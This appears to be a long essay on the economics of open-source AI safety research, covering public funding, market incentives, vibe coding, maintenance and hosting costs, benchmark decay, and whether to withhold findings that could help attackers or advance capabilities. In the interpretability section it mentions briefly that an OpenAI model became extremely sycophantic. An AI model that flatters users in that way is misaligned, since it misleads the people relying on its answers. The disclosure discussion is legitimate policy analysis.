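British taxpayers paid for a tool that anyone in the world can use. Hemel and Larrimore Ouellette (2016), in *Knowledge Goods and Nation-States*, explain why that can make sense. A self-interested state counts only the benefit to its own citizens, so it will usually spend something, but less than would be best for the world.

The example of the nine laboratories shows how this works if they become nine countries and one of them has three times as much at stake as each of the others. Spending G is again in thousands of dollars. The marginal benefit to the large country is 30/√G, so it keeps paying until

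30/√G = 1, so G = 900.

It spends $900,000 and gets a benefit worth $1.8 million. Another thousand dollars of research would now bring each of the other eight only about $333, so they contribute nothing and enjoy a benefit of $600,000 each. The large country has no reason to regret the arrangement. If all nine decided together, however, they would stop when

(30 + 8 × 10)/√G = 1, so G = 12,100.

The country with the most at stake supplies all the research, but this is only about 7% of the optimal amount. Someone who looked only at how useful the free tool was to everyone could easily miss the shortfall.

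Britain also benefits from foreign users. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect and is a founder of Meridian Labs, told the UK AI Security Institute that hundreds of users had contributed to Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect and helps to improve Inspect itself. The institute later worked with Meridian on Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing the long transcripts that tests produce. NIST, the American standards agency, used Scout in its case studies and helped Scout's developers design features around NIST's needs. NIST is in one sense free-riding on British spending, but it is also giving British testers the benefit of its experience.

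States have motives other than a direct return, and Hemel and Larrimore Ouellette consider national security, social norms and domestic politics. Reciprocity seems to have played some part in the release of Inspect. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Unveils Platform to Accelerate Safe AI Development* quotes Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, as calling the release "our effort to contribute back". He was referring to developers who had published their training data and code as well as their models, and he named GPT-NeoX, OLMo and Pythia.

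Other countries have no obligation to reciprocate when a government funds free safety tools. A treaty signed by most states requires them to protect patents and copyrights, which lets a country that pays for new knowledge recover some of the cost from foreign users. Hemel and Larrimore Ouellette point out that no comparable treaty requires states to pay for grants, prizes or government research. A government that uses an open-source licence gives up charging foreigners, so it gets only its own benefit and whatever other countries volunteer.

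Goodwill of this kind has limits. Inspect Evals, maintained by Arcadia Impact, is a shared collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. Its users include the British institute, its American counterpart, METR and the RAND research organisation. The project still had to ask for $50,000 on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, to keep operating while it looked for more varied funding. Manifund approved the request. The shortfall may only have been a matter of timing, but $50,000 is a small sum for any of those users, and each could reasonably hope that another would pay it.

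### Safety as a way to win customers

Companies may also invest in safety because accidents lose them business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. In one example, several travel agencies use the same chatbot provider. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, this hurts the agency's reputation but not the provider's, at least in the main version of the model.

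The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, for instance by collecting more training data. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the firms compete for customers.

If the provider has collected n batches of safety data, they are worth n^ρ of a firm's own batches, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to any one firm's work. Each firm has a target level of safety, k_m, and adds

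k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

A firm therefore makes up whatever the provider leaves undone, and adds nothing if the provider has already reached the target. The target itself is

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here b is how much a firm's costs depend on safety training, A is how much its profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of a batch of data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. The target rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the price of data.

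Competing firms set a higher safety target than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, so it can sell more, and some of the extra customers come from its competitors. Winning those customers raises the firm's profit, but it only moves sales from one firm to another. Suppose five firms sell products halfway along Tsoy's scale of similarity, β is 1, and the other values give a target of 100 batches. Under the same formulas, industry profit would be highest at about 65 batches, while firms and consumers together would do best at about 104. In this example, competition therefore produces more safety than is best for industry profit and slightly less than is best for the market as a whole. With more firms or more similar products, the target could exceed both levels.

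Competition does not always help, because it also reduces the profits that firms use to pay for safety. In Tsoy's model, each firm's target falls as the number of firms rises.

The provider has a weaker incentive. It can charge more for a safer model, but it bargains only after doing the safety work and gets only part of the value it has created. Suppose it gets half of that value, a batch of data costs the provider $100 and costs a firm $3,200, and ρ is one half, so 1,600 of the provider's batches are worth 40 of a firm's.

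| | What the provider chooses | What would suit the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's batches | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Their worth to each firm, in its own batches | 40 | 80 |
| Batches each firm adds | 60 | 20 |
| Total spent on safety data | $1,120,000 | $960,000 |

Going from 1,600 batches to 6,400 would cost the provider $480,000 and save the five firms $640,000. The provider would recover only half of that saving, $320,000, through higher fees, so it stops at 1,600. The firms would be willing to pay it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, and nobody negotiates for all five.

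Each firm ends up with the same 100 batches' worth of safety in both columns. The provider's underinvestment does not make the products less safe, because the firms fill the gap, but it costs $160,000 because they pay five times for similar work that the provider could have done once for everyone. The market in this example supplies enough safety, but too little of it is shared through free research outputs. A subsidy to the provider would help, and Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of its cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

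Tsoy's model excludes the catastrophic risks that worry most safety researchers and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. Customers notice these errors and can switch to a competitor. This pressure doesn't extend to catastrophic risks because, as Trout noted, most of the victims would not be the company's customers. The companies in Tsoy's model also have no reason to publish anything, since a firm that wins customers by being safer than its competitors would want to keep its methods secret.

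### When AI agents use the code and nobody reads the manual

The signalling incentive depends on an audience, and sales of paid extras depend on visitors. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that AI is taking both away. In vibe coding, a person describes the software they want and an AI agent builds it by choosing and combining open-source packages. The person may never learn which packages the agent used. They don't read the documentation, report bugs, recommend the project to a colleague or notice that its maker sells a professional version.

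Tailwind CSS, a popular free toolkit for styling web pages, seems to have suffered from this. Downloads have kept rising, but Koren and colleagues quote its creator as saying that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Revenue fell much further than traffic, so lost visits may not be the whole explanation. Customers who can ask an AI for a page design may also have less need to buy one. Tailwind is a single case, but Koren and colleagues also cite a study with firmer evidence. It found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, by about 25% within six months, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT.

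Koren and colleagues built a model to work out what happens to the supply of free software. A developer pays to create a package, finds out how good it is, and shares it if the rewards from users will cover the cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining it. AI affects this decision in opposite ways. It makes existing packages easier to build on, which lowers the cost of new ones. It also reduces the reward, because only people who use a package directly bring its maker attention or income. If a share v of all use goes through AI agents, the average reward per user falls from π to

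(1 − v)π.

The loss of reward is by far the larger effect. If 70% of use goes through agents, then under Koren and colleagues' preferred parameter values, development becomes about 12% cheaper but the reward falls by 70%. Their formulas imply that the number of shared packages also falls by 70%, and that the collection's total value to users falls by a little over a third, even though each remaining package is easier to use. Having fewer packages also makes new software more expensive to write, which reduces supply further.

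AI increases supply in another version of the model, where developers use AI to write packages but users still deal with those packages directly. Developers' costs fall and their rewards stay the same. At the same 70% level, developers would start about 16% more projects, and the average quality of shared packages would rise by about 5%. The number of shared packages would not change, because tougher competition for users would keep the extra projects private. Koren and colleagues think this describes the short run, before ordinary users also turn to agents.

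The gloomier result depends heavily on how much AI reduces the cost of writing software. Koren and colleagues based their estimate partly on experiments in which coding assistants raised productivity by 26% to 56%, and agents have improved a great deal since then. They acknowledge that larger gains would strengthen the effect that encourages supply. They also assume that development requires human labour, so their model may overstate the future cost of maintenance if agents come to do most of it. But agents can also add to a maintainer's work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, estimated that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were worthless AI-generated text that volunteers still had to check.

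If 70% of use went through agents, the reward per user could fall by only about 11% before developers created fewer packages than they did before. If all of a project's income depended on use, each user who came through an agent would have to bring in at least 84% as much as a direct user. If those users brought in nothing, at least 84% of the income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the package, such as grants and company contracts. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share subscription revenue with the makers of the packages their agents load, as music streaming services pay for songs. That might work for a toolkit with millions of users, but an interpretability library with a few hundred would probably earn very little from it. Sponsorship from individual users also depends on their knowing the project exists.

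Some safety tools are more exposed to this problem than others. The British government pays for Inspect whether people or agents run it, and Anthropic built Petri because it needed to test Claude. Their makers' main rewards don't depend on anyone visiting a website. The model is more worrying for libraries written by students and independent researchers, whose main reward is reputation. When an agent installs such a library, the researcher who asked for the analysis may not know whom to credit or hire. The author may still write the code for their own research, but would have less reason to document, publish and maintain it for other people.

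## The case that sharing knowledge has real costs

The argument for free release starts from the premise that ideas are non-rival. Critics can accept this and still object that almost everything people need to use an idea is rival. Somebody has to turn private code into something outsiders can run, repair it when the models it works with change, teach people to understand its results, and pay for the computers.

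If those costs are large, making the idea free may achieve little. A laboratory that would have to hire two specialists to apply a method saves hardly anything when the inventors waive a fee. Free access can also do harm by encouraging people to use a maintainer's time and a host's servers as if, like the idea itself, they could not be used up. On this view, a sponsor with $1 million might do more good by paying people to repair and apply existing work than by funding another free tool.

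### Getting private code ready for strangers

Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia, a free website of interpretability tools, in the summer of 2023 but did not release its code until March 2025. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) explains that preparing the release took a lot of work. The team had to think about security and whether later updates would break other people's copies, and the database's structure was changing from week to week. The team eventually paused most major changes for about two months to reorganise, clean up and document the code.

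Researchers who used the site therefore went without most of the new functions the team could have built in that time. Because of the release, the team also had to change the database more cautiously, and it still had tutorials and automated tests to write. Lin thought the biggest risk was that outsiders would find the code too badly documented or organised to use. Licensing is usually a smaller job, but somebody has to choose a licence and check that the terms on any borrowed code and data allow the release.

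Lin expected the effort to be worthwhile because outside researchers could now write the parts their research needed. Previously, every joint project with them had required Neuronpedia's own engineers, who were in short supply. Lin still expected the team to do most of the work at first. The two-month figure comes from one team with a large website, several connected services and more than four terabytes of data. A researcher who publishes a short script with a paper might need only an afternoon.

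### New models break old tools

A safety tool can stop being useful even if its code stays the same. Interpretability software reads the numbers inside a model at particular points, and model developers keep rearranging those points. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes interp-engine, a free program that now runs Neuronpedia's tools. It gives researchers 34 standard places to read or alter the internal numbers of models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The team compared interp-engine's results with those of other programs on more than 50 models, found errors in some of the other programs, and plans to repeat the comparison periodically. Lin expects to keep adding models as they appear. The arrival of new models also affects other shared libraries, such as TransformerLens.

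Larger models can require a new program even when the method stays the same. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the problem. With a small model, a researcher can attach a few lines of code that save the model's internal numbers. The software that runs very large models merges requests as they arrive to keep the processors busy, so one batch can contain pieces of many requests. The researcher's code must then match the numbers to the right requests.

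Very few people may be doing this work. In an early-2024 Manifund funding request, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin reported working more than 70 hours a week and doing all of Neuronpedia's coding, design, bug fixing and fundraising. The project later became part of a small group called Decode Research. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, a funder regretted that the group's main member with a research background had left, and was glad that another researcher wanted to join. When such a person leaves, the code remains available, but the knowledge of why it works the way it does may be lost.

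GitHub's *$100 million for open source* (2026) calls maintainer burnout one of the biggest risks to the supply of software that other software depends on. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, was promoting its own sponsorship service at the time, but Lin's working hours make the claim easy to believe.

### AI agents can do the work or add to it

Coding agents should make upkeep cheaper. When Neuronpedia's code came out in 2025, Lin reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had built a new application from Neuronpedia's parts after a single instruction, with no human fixes. Lin added files to help such agents understand the code and encouraged contributors to use them. By August 2026 the team had built interp-engine with help from AI, which Lin said the team directed and checked carefully.

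The same team has also had to discourage volunteers from submitting raw AI output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) listed several jobs for volunteers that May, including better tests for a new interpretability tool, and asked people not to paste the job into an AI system and send back whatever came out. Lin and Chanin use AI for coding all the time, so their objection was to work that no person had directed. The maintainer of curl had a worse version of the same problem with worthless AI-written security reports.

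AI has made contributions much easier to write, but somebody still has to check them. Suppose checking a contribution takes a maintainer half an hour, and a good one saves five hours of work. If 100 contributions arrive and 30 are good, the maintainer spends 50 hours to save 150. Now suppose AI raises the number to 400, of which 32 are good. The maintainer then spends 200 hours to save 160. If the maintainer's own AI tools cut the checking time to 15 minutes per contribution, checking takes 100 hours and is worthwhile again, but the net saving is 60 hours, down from the original 100.

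These accounts suggest that agents reduce upkeep work for maintainers who direct them but add to it for maintainers who receive other people's unchecked output. The accounts come from people describing their own projects, and none compares a maintainer's hours before and after agents came into use. An agent that could reliably reject bad contributions would remove much of this added work.

### What a paper leaves out

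Arrow called knowledge a free good but said that the biggest cost of transmitting it is in "its assimilation", not in producing or distributing it. Jefferson's candle, by contrast, makes learning look effortless. Stehr (2020), in *Knowledge as a public good and knowledge as a commodity*, takes Arrow's remark from a 2014 book by the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Bruce Greenwald.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. In one experiment the paper cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

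A simplified version of their model is

K = M + γ(S + T).

K is the technical knowledge a firm gains, M is what it learns from its own research, S is what leaks from competitors, and T is what comes from outside the industry, such as from universities. Absorptive capacity, γ, rises with the firm's own research and ranges from 0, where the firm gets nothing from a free paper, to 1.

In the model, more free research can also give a laboratory a reason to do more of its own, an effect that the example of the nine laboratories left out. Suppose a laboratory has a γ of 0.1, and hiring a specialist would add 5 units of original findings and raise γ to 0.3. If there are 50 units of outside research to learn from, the specialist is worth 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 15 units. If sponsors increase the outside research to 200 units, the same specialist is worth 45. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) had already shown in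 *Innovation and Learning* that leaks between competitors may raise a whole industry's research spending, contrary to the usual prediction.

They tested the idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturing firms in the mid-1970s. Protection from copying raised research spending more in industries that relied on applied science than in those that relied on basic science, where learning is generally harder. This fits the theory, since a firm loses less to imitators when imitation takes skill, and gains more from having researchers who can follow other people's work. But they had no direct measure of how hard learning was, and manufacturing in the 1970s was very different from AI.

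Cohen and Levinthal also argued that the faster a field moves, the more staff a firm needs to keep up. If that holds for AI safety, each new free paper adds a little to the staff time needed to follow the field.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. One British group made what it believed was an exact copy, could not get it to work and gave up.

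Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to prove you had done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. But the experts also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins calls the missing know-how tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use but haven't put into words, and may not be able to.

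Teaching others to build the laser also took up researchers' time. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries increased. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that invitations to lectures and conferences had halted his development programme for a year.

Collins (2001) reports a case similar to the laser in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat some Russian measurements of sapphire, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

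Software should be easier to reproduce than a laser, because a user can download the exact code that produced a result. But having the code doesn't tell users how far to trust its output. The tool that Lin and Chanin wanted volunteers to test translates a model's internal numbers into plain English. They warn that its explanations can be wrong, and a newcomer may have no way of knowing when a fluent explanation is mistaken. Open code probably removes much of the difficulty Collins found in building the apparatus, but much less of the difficulty in judging its results.

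### Charging for delivery

Users run a downloaded library on their own computers, but a hosted tool needs servers that someone else has to provide. In 2024, Lin requested $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year. Servers and databases accounted for $3,000 to $5,000 a month, or roughly 14% to 24% of the total, and most of the rest was for living costs and taxes. The request is long out of date. At the time, the site could run a tiny model on ordinary processors, but it now hosts models more than a hundred times larger.

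Some computing is a one-off expense. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* describes a grant, intended entirely for computing, to produce 40 million pages on Neuronpedia, each about one feature inside a model. Once the pages exist, serving another reader costs almost nothing, but each live request requires the server to run the model again. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin limited each user of the new translation tool to 120 requests an hour by default and invited researchers who needed more to write to them. In August, Lin said that the faster interp-engine would let Neuronpedia raise its limits and host larger models.

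Sharing a host can also save money. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service for studying the insides of AI models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* describes remote access to models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, so each research group doesn't have to run its own copy. Use of the service is still rival, but sharing it costs less than having every university buy the same machines.

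In *Knowledge as a Global Public Good*, Stiglitz, then the World Bank's chief economist, answered the objection that transmitting knowledge is costly. He compared acquiring knowledge to fetching water from a public lake, which may take effort even though the water is free. A private company can charge the marginal cost of transmitting knowledge while the knowledge itself stays free.

Charging for use works well for hosting. Neuronpedia could charge for each live request and still let anyone download the code and data. Its hourly limit is a rough substitute for a price. The limit suits students, who have no budget, but a careless request uses up as much of the allowance as an important one.

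Charging users the marginal cost covers only delivery. Suppose a hosted tool costs $48,000 a year for servers and $200,000 for staff, and answers 4.8 million requests at one cent of computing each. Charging a cent per request would raise $48,000, which covers the servers but not the staff, so preparing and maintaining the code would still need a subsidy. Individual help is the exception, since a maintainer could sell it by the hour, as Sendmail's company sold support.

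Learning is harder to fit into the scheme. An expert can charge for a course, but much of what learning takes is the learner's own time, which the learner has to spend whatever the price of the course. Stiglitz did not think free knowledge would spread by itself. He credited the success of countries such as South Korea partly to heavy investment in secondary and higher education, especially in science and technology. His reply shows that the expense of transmitting knowledge is no reason to charge for the knowledge itself, but not that people will be able to use the knowledge once they have it.

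### Tests that wear out

Benchmarks become less informative as models improve and as developers train on the questions, and no delivery charge can cover that loss. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes how this happens.

In their model, an AI system's score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B.

Here q is how good the system really is, ξ is systematic error (such as a boost from having seen the answers), and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the best current systems. The variance of the noise is proportional to 1/B², so halving B quadruples it.

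B is a weighted sum over the questions, and each question contributes

φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is its difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z is how far the question has leaked, from 0 to 1. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. A question that every system gets right, or every system gets wrong, does little to tell them apart.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally weighted questions. Twenty match the ability of the best systems and count for 1 each, and the other 80 are too easy and count for 0, so B is 20. If publication then raises z to one half for every question, B falls to 10 and the variance of the noise quadruples. If systems improve until only five questions still match their ability, B falls to 2.5 and the variance is 64 times its original value. Esposito and Zhang give the real example of SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test on which AI systems passed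 the human score within 18 months.

Writing new benchmark questions costs money. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists a $70,000 contribution in March 2025 just for improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group had already released. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of replacing questions rises at an increasing rate as AI systems improve, because fewer people can write questions hard enough to distinguish between the systems. Their evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

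The pay data support the claim that this kind of judgement is scarce. They are weaker evidence about how fast costs will rise, since they come from one platform and cover many tasks besides writing benchmark questions. AI may also help write replacement benchmarks. Anthropic's Bloom already automatically generates new scenarios for testing behaviour, so those tests should be cheaper to renew than a set of expert exam questions.

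Stiglitz's charge doesn't help here, because sending someone a list of questions costs almost nothing and the damage comes later. Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the questions in current use secret and publishing everything else, including who runs the benchmark, how they choose the experts, how they check for leaks and when they retire old questions. They want publicly funded, independent institutes to do this, because a company could fill its own secret test with questions that favor its models.

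Secrecy has a drawback too, because outsiders can't spot mistakes in questions they haven't seen. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing questions as it retires them. Until then, it would have to turn down researchers who asked for questions still in use, including honest ones who only wanted to check them.

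## The case for withholding some safety research

An institute may keep its benchmark questions secret to preserve their value, but some researchers want to withhold certain safety findings because other people could use them to do harm. The argument for free release is that serving one more user costs almost nothing. The cost is just as low when that user wants to get round a model's safeguards, or to build a more powerful model before anyone knows how to control it.

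### Weighing good uses against harmful ones

Suppose N safety teams would each gain b from a finding, and M other users would each cause harm h with it. Publishing does more good than harm if

Nb > Mh.

Suppose 200 safety teams would each gain $50,000 from a published finding, for a total benefit of $10 million. Suppose also that five AI developers could use the finding to make their models more powerful, and would harm other people by doing so. The researchers should publish only if the average harm per developer is less than $2 million, because above that the total harm exceeds the benefit, even though the safety teams outnumber the developers forty to one.

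Nobody can estimate h anywhere near that closely. People even disagree about whether it is positive, since those who welcome faster AI progress would count the developers' use as another benefit.

The harm also depends on what would happen without publication. Suppose the $3 million builds up evenly over three years, and the developers would find the result by themselves after one year. Publishing then adds only the first year's harm, which is $1 million per developer or $5 million in total. This is less than the $10 million benefit, so the researchers should publish. But if the safety teams would also have the result after a year, perhaps because another group is about to publish it, publishing adds only the first year's gains. These are a third of the $10 million, or about $3.3 million, which is less than the harm.

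Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, accept that publishing research does less harm if attackers would have discovered it anyway. But they reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same work, because every group could say this and all of them would then publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

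### The 2023 argument about interpretability

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered whether people should publish interpretability research, since understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve. They worried about capability spillovers, in which safety research unintentionally helps make AI systems more powerful. An interpretability finding might directly suggest a better design, give engineers an idea to pursue, or speed up their experiments by showing what a model has learned. At the time, they knew of only two papers on improving models that were mainly motivated by interpretability research.

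They did not find that record very reassuring. Interpretability might have done little for capabilities because it was not yet useful for much, and they expected its usefulness for safety and for capabilities to grow together. In the test, if better tools double both b and h, the right decision stays the same but the loss from a wrong one doubles. The case for secrecy gets stronger only if h grows faster than b.

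Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few findings would probably account for most of the impact. If one finding in 100 causes $2 billion of harm and the other 99 cause none, the average harm is $20 million per finding, twice the benefit in the example above. But a researcher who published five findings would have about a 95% chance of seeing no harm, and might conclude that publishing was safe. Nobody can take back a finding once it is online, so Hobbhahn and Chan advised caution by default. They proposed that researchers first show work with high potential to advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. They thought basic insights into how networks work were the riskiest, and that further examples of a known mechanism carried very little risk.

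Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported interpretability research but expected it to produce serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. Soares thought the field would have to go private before then, although it did not seem close to any major capability advance and closing it would slow its growth. If able to coordinate everyone, Soares would have created a large interpretability community whose members shared findings freely with each other, kept them from outsiders and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares thought keeping ordinary capabilities research private was a much higher priority.

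There were good objections to secrecy. Publishing brings in new researchers and lets others find mistakes. Far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so an open finding could speed up the smaller field proportionally more. Secrecy also does more harm if interpretability improves the way open-source software does, through thousands of small changes by its users, than if a single insight solves it. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, suggested that work too risky to publish may often be better left undone.

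### Capability spillovers since then

The best-documented spillover started with an interpretability paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is a part of a language model that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. In a replication, Redwood Research, a safety group, replaced such a head with a simple version of this rule and recovered about 65% of what the head had contributed to the model's predictions.

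Engineers were looking for an alternative to attention, the mechanism that lets a standard language model compare each word with all the earlier ones, that would require less computation. State-space models keep a running summary of the text instead, which takes less computation on long documents but makes it harder to recall a particular word. Research on induction heads gave the designers of these models a specific target. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, written in 2023, describes two designs inspired by that research, H3 and Hyena. The author thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the downsides of publishing more seriously because of this example.

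*Mamba* (2023) introduced another state-space model and used the induction-head task as one of its tests. A small version trained on sequences of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) solved the task perfectly on sequences of up to about a million tokens by remembering the relevant token and ignoring the rest. Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that induction heads directly influenced the part of Mamba's design that makes this possible.

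The 2023 prediction about these architectures has not held up well. Many released models, including Nemotron-H and Qwen3.5, now combine a few ordinary attention layers with many layers of linear attention, which also avoids comparing every pair of words, according to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026). *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reported that such a hybrid beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) then introduced an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on the same attention module, and *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes other features that the model inherited from Kimi Linear.

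This shows that mechanisms related to attention that use less compute succeeded, but not how much interpretability research contributed to them. Kimi K3 resembles the models that induction heads inspired, which is much weaker evidence of influence than an explicit acknowledgment would be. Engineers might also have arrived at similar designs without the 2022 paper.

Interpretability has also helped with selecting training data. *AttentionInfluence* (2025) describes a way to choose training text using retrieval heads, which interpretability researchers had identified as the parts of a model that fetch relevant information from earlier in a document. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that estimated how much each training demonstration helped or hurt, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data.

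These cases are still unusual. Orgad and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers citing interpretability papers usually do not credit them with changing how people train, design or evaluate models. Citations probably miss some spillovers, since engineers at companies can use a finding without publishing anything. The largest spillover from safety research may have come from outside interpretability. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as an alignment technique, and it made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought in money for more capabilities research.

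Some of this help is now intended. Goodfire's *intentional design*, published in February 2026, sets out the company's plan to guide what models learn in training. The stated aim is for models to share human values, but developers could presumably use the same control to make models more capable. Orgad and colleagues count better performance, as well as better safety, as a success for interpretability. Researchers who see better performance as a drawback would count the same result against the work.

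The safety benefit is uncertain too. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) listed several ways in which interpretability had improved models but could not point to a success story in safety. When an OpenAI model became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. Anthropic has since made a start by examining a Claude model's internal activity as part of a safety audit.

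Better accounting would help, but AI companies are not close to having it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels for a single week, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. The paper also models what happens when safety work advances capabilities. An inspector could then check every hour of computing spent on safety and still not know how much of it had made the models more powerful.

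### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Capability spillovers come from developers trying to build better products. Other findings help people who want to cause harm. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publishing such findings helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

AI researchers have borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from computer security, where people usually warn a software's maker about a flaw before publishing it. This works well because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone automatically, and because attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear research is an extreme case, since the design of a uranium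 centrifuge can help someone make a weapon but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI is often closer to the locks, because it exploits social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would mean monitoring everyone's conversations. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases. It leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, which could outweigh that loss.

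Under this framework, the case for publishing a weakness in an AI model depends partly on who runs the model. A company can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Publishing an attack on a downloaded model is therefore more like publishing the master-key method.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this level of skill the "Goldilocks zone". AI agents are probably changing who is in it, by helping less skilled people apply published work and helping experts rediscover what others have withheld. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate with AI than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. If so, developers could turn a finding into a more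 powerful model before safety teams had made much use of it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, agree that interpretability methods can help attackers as well as defenders. They recommend that researchers weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and work with developers to fix problems first. But they do not think this justifies restricting all interpretability research, since openness also lets independent researchers find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Their approach seems reasonable for attacks on particular models, where developers have something to fix, but it offers less guidance on capability spillovers, where they don't.

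### Secrecy that protects a company

Companies have other reasons to keep safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS research programme, uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important work for the sake of sales or reputation. A company can attract business customers if it seems the only safe supplier. If regulation tightens, a company that already has the necessary methods will have an advantage over its competitors. It might also hide a problem it has not yet solved, or a method that works but costs too much, so that nobody can criticise it for not using that method.

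Suppose a harmless finding is worth $10 million to the 200 safety teams, but publishing it would cost the company that made it $500,000 in lost sales. Competitors would gain most of what the company lost. Publishing is clearly better overall, but the company has no financial reason to do it. A sponsor could pay the company a little over $500,000 to release the work. If the finding were dangerous, however, the sponsor would be paying for harm, so it needs to know whether the finding is harmless or dangerous.

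The essay's author is confident that the leading AI companies keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why. The evidence is mostly statements from a few current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the safety work there was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he acknowledged that other employees might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported meeting resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. French-Owen and Gao may both be right, since French-Owen was describing safety work that mainly addressed practical problems such as abuse and hate speech.

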